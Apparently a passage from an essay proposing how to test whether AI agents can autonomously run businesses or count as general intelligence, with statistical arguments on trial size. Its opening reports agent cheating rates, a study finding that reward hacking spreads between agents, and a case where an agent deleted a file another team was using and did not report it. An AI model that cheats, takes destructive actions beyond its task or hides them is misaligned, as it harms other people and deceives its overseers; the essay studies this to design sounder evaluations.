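Finally, someone has to check for cheating, because agents differ widely in how often they do it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage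 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Even the lowest of these rates is too high to ignore in a long trial. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 independent tasks, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. In a business, cheating could mean posting a fake review or sending an invoice for work the agent never did. NIST encourages evaluators to read agents' transcripts, which are far more revealing than a final score. It used software to find suspicious runs and people to confirm them, but warns that it may have missed some cheating.

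The agents should also be unable to see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads by example. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A single dishonest agent could spoil a whole trial if all the agents shared a message board.

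### A trial of Huang's claim

To meet these requirements, the organisers of a trial could recruit 300 people who want to start a business, have some work experience and have never founded a successful company. They would pair each person with an agent that starts on the same day in the same country. Each of the 600 businesses would get $50,000 and the same instruction, to make as much lawful profit as possible in twelve months. Nobody would suggest a product, because noticing an opportunity is part of what Huang's example requires.

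The law generally requires a person to sign for a company, so each agent gets a human representative who signs documents and can refuse to do anything illegal, but gives no advice. The agent may hire staff with its own money, as Fridman's definition allows. Judges accepted by both supporters and critics of the claim then read the records to see who chose the product, set the prices and handled the first serious problem. If an employee did all of this, the business counts as her work rather than the agent's.

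An independent accountant works out the profit after deducting computing costs, wages, fees and tax. The books stay open for another three months, so an agent can't improve its result by ignoring refunds and unpaid bills. If a business sends spam or commits fraud, the organisers close it and count it as a failure, whether an agent or a person runs it.

The founders' own time is hard to account for. A person who makes $20,000 in a year of full-time work has earned less than a job would have paid, while the cost of the agent's work is already in its computing bill. The fairest solution is to report the founders' profit both before and after subtracting a normal wage. A third group, made up of founders who use agents, would also be valuable because many founders already work that way. If they did much better than the agents alone, the difference would show how much a person still contributes.

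The trial would cost up to $30 million for two groups. That is a lot for a university, but Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in August was about that much every 40 minutes. A bigger difficulty is the speed at which models improve, because a year-old result may describe an obsolete agent. The organisers could start a new batch every three months and publish results along the way. A success would remain informative after newer models came out, but a failure would apply only to the models in the trial.

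### Why the billion-dollar bar is hard to fail

Suppose none of the 300 agents builds a company worth $1 billion. If each has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n runs succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 agents, that limit is about 1%.

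Showing that agents succeed at most 1% of the time would hardly test Huang's claim, because human founders succeed far less often than that. If one founder in 10,000 builds a billion-dollar company, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 people in the trial would build one either. To show that agents are less likely to succeed than these founders, a trial would need about 30,000 agents, and all of them would have to fail. At $50,000 per agent, that would cost $1.5 billion.

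A success would be far more informative than a failure, because one-in-a-million luck would almost never show up among only 300 agents. The billion-dollar test can therefore confirm that agents have some real ability to build such companies, but a failure would hardly refute it, so someone who believes Huang would risk almost nothing by agreeing to the test.

Lower thresholds test more because people reach them often enough for failure to mean something. The human success rates in this table are invented, apart from being plausible in their order:

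| Result within the trial | Share of founders who achieve it | Expected number out of 300 | Chance that 300 equally able agents all fail | Failures in a row needed to show agents are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any profit | 30% | 90 | Almost 0% | About 10 |
| $100,000 profit | 3% | 9 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| $1 million profit | 0.3% | 0.9 | 41% | About 1,000 |
| A company worth $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% | About 30,000 |

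If agents matched human founders, there would be only a 1-in-10,000 chance that no agent made $100,000. The trial could also detect smaller differences. If 90 of the founders and 60 of the agents made a profit, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 30 businesses in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −12 to 32 points, and the trial couldn't show which group was better.

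These calculations treat the agents as independent, and copies of one model may not be. They might all have the same idea in the first week and then compete for the same customers. A common way to allow for this is to work out how many independent agents the group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here c is the correlation between the results of any two agents. If c is only 0.05, then 300 agents provide as much evidence as about 19 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 16% instead of 1%. Using several different models and keeping the agents apart would help lower c.

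### From one business to general intelligence

A profitable company would show that an agent can do the many kinds of work that business involves, but not that the same agent could teach history, plan a hospital's staffing or translate a novel. Testing the "general" part of AGI would require a second trial with a wide range of work.

One test would be to draw 50 occupations at random from an official list of jobs that people do mainly at a computer. The same agent would spend a month in each job, with no changes except the ones it makes itself. A month is long enough to show whether the agent improves with practice. Judges would assess its work without knowing whether it came from the agent or from someone who does that job for a living. If the agent matched the median worker in all 50 jobs, the share of such jobs that it can't do would be below about 6%, with 95% confidence by the rule of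 three.

An agent that failed in several of the 50 occupations would be unable to replace most computer workers, but it could still be as general as a person, since no human could match the median worker in all 50 after a month in each. Comparing AI with a typical adult would require typical adults to spend a month in each of the same jobs. The two sides would need to choose the median worker or the typical adult as the baseline before the trial, because its results couldn't settle which meaning of AGI to prefer.

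They could also agree in advance on what each result would mean:

| Possible result | Claim it would support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do valuable work, but people often have to correct or rescue them | Useful agent | Autonomy |
| Agents match professionals in some of the 50 jobs, reliably and without help | Autonomous worker in those jobs | Breadth |
| Agents make a profit about as often as the founders, and about as much | Autonomous business | Evidence about other kinds of work |
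| One agent builds a billion-dollar company and nearly all the others lose money | Possibly an autonomous business, if new copies of that agent also succeed | A way to rule out luck |
| Agents match professionals in nearly all 50 jobs and improve with practice | General intelligence, for work at a computer | Physical work, which some definitions include |
| Agents match typical adults in nearly all 50 jobs, but not professionals | General intelligence, if the standard is a typical adult | The ability to replace specialists |
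| Agents do well only in runs where they cheated | None of these | An honest success |
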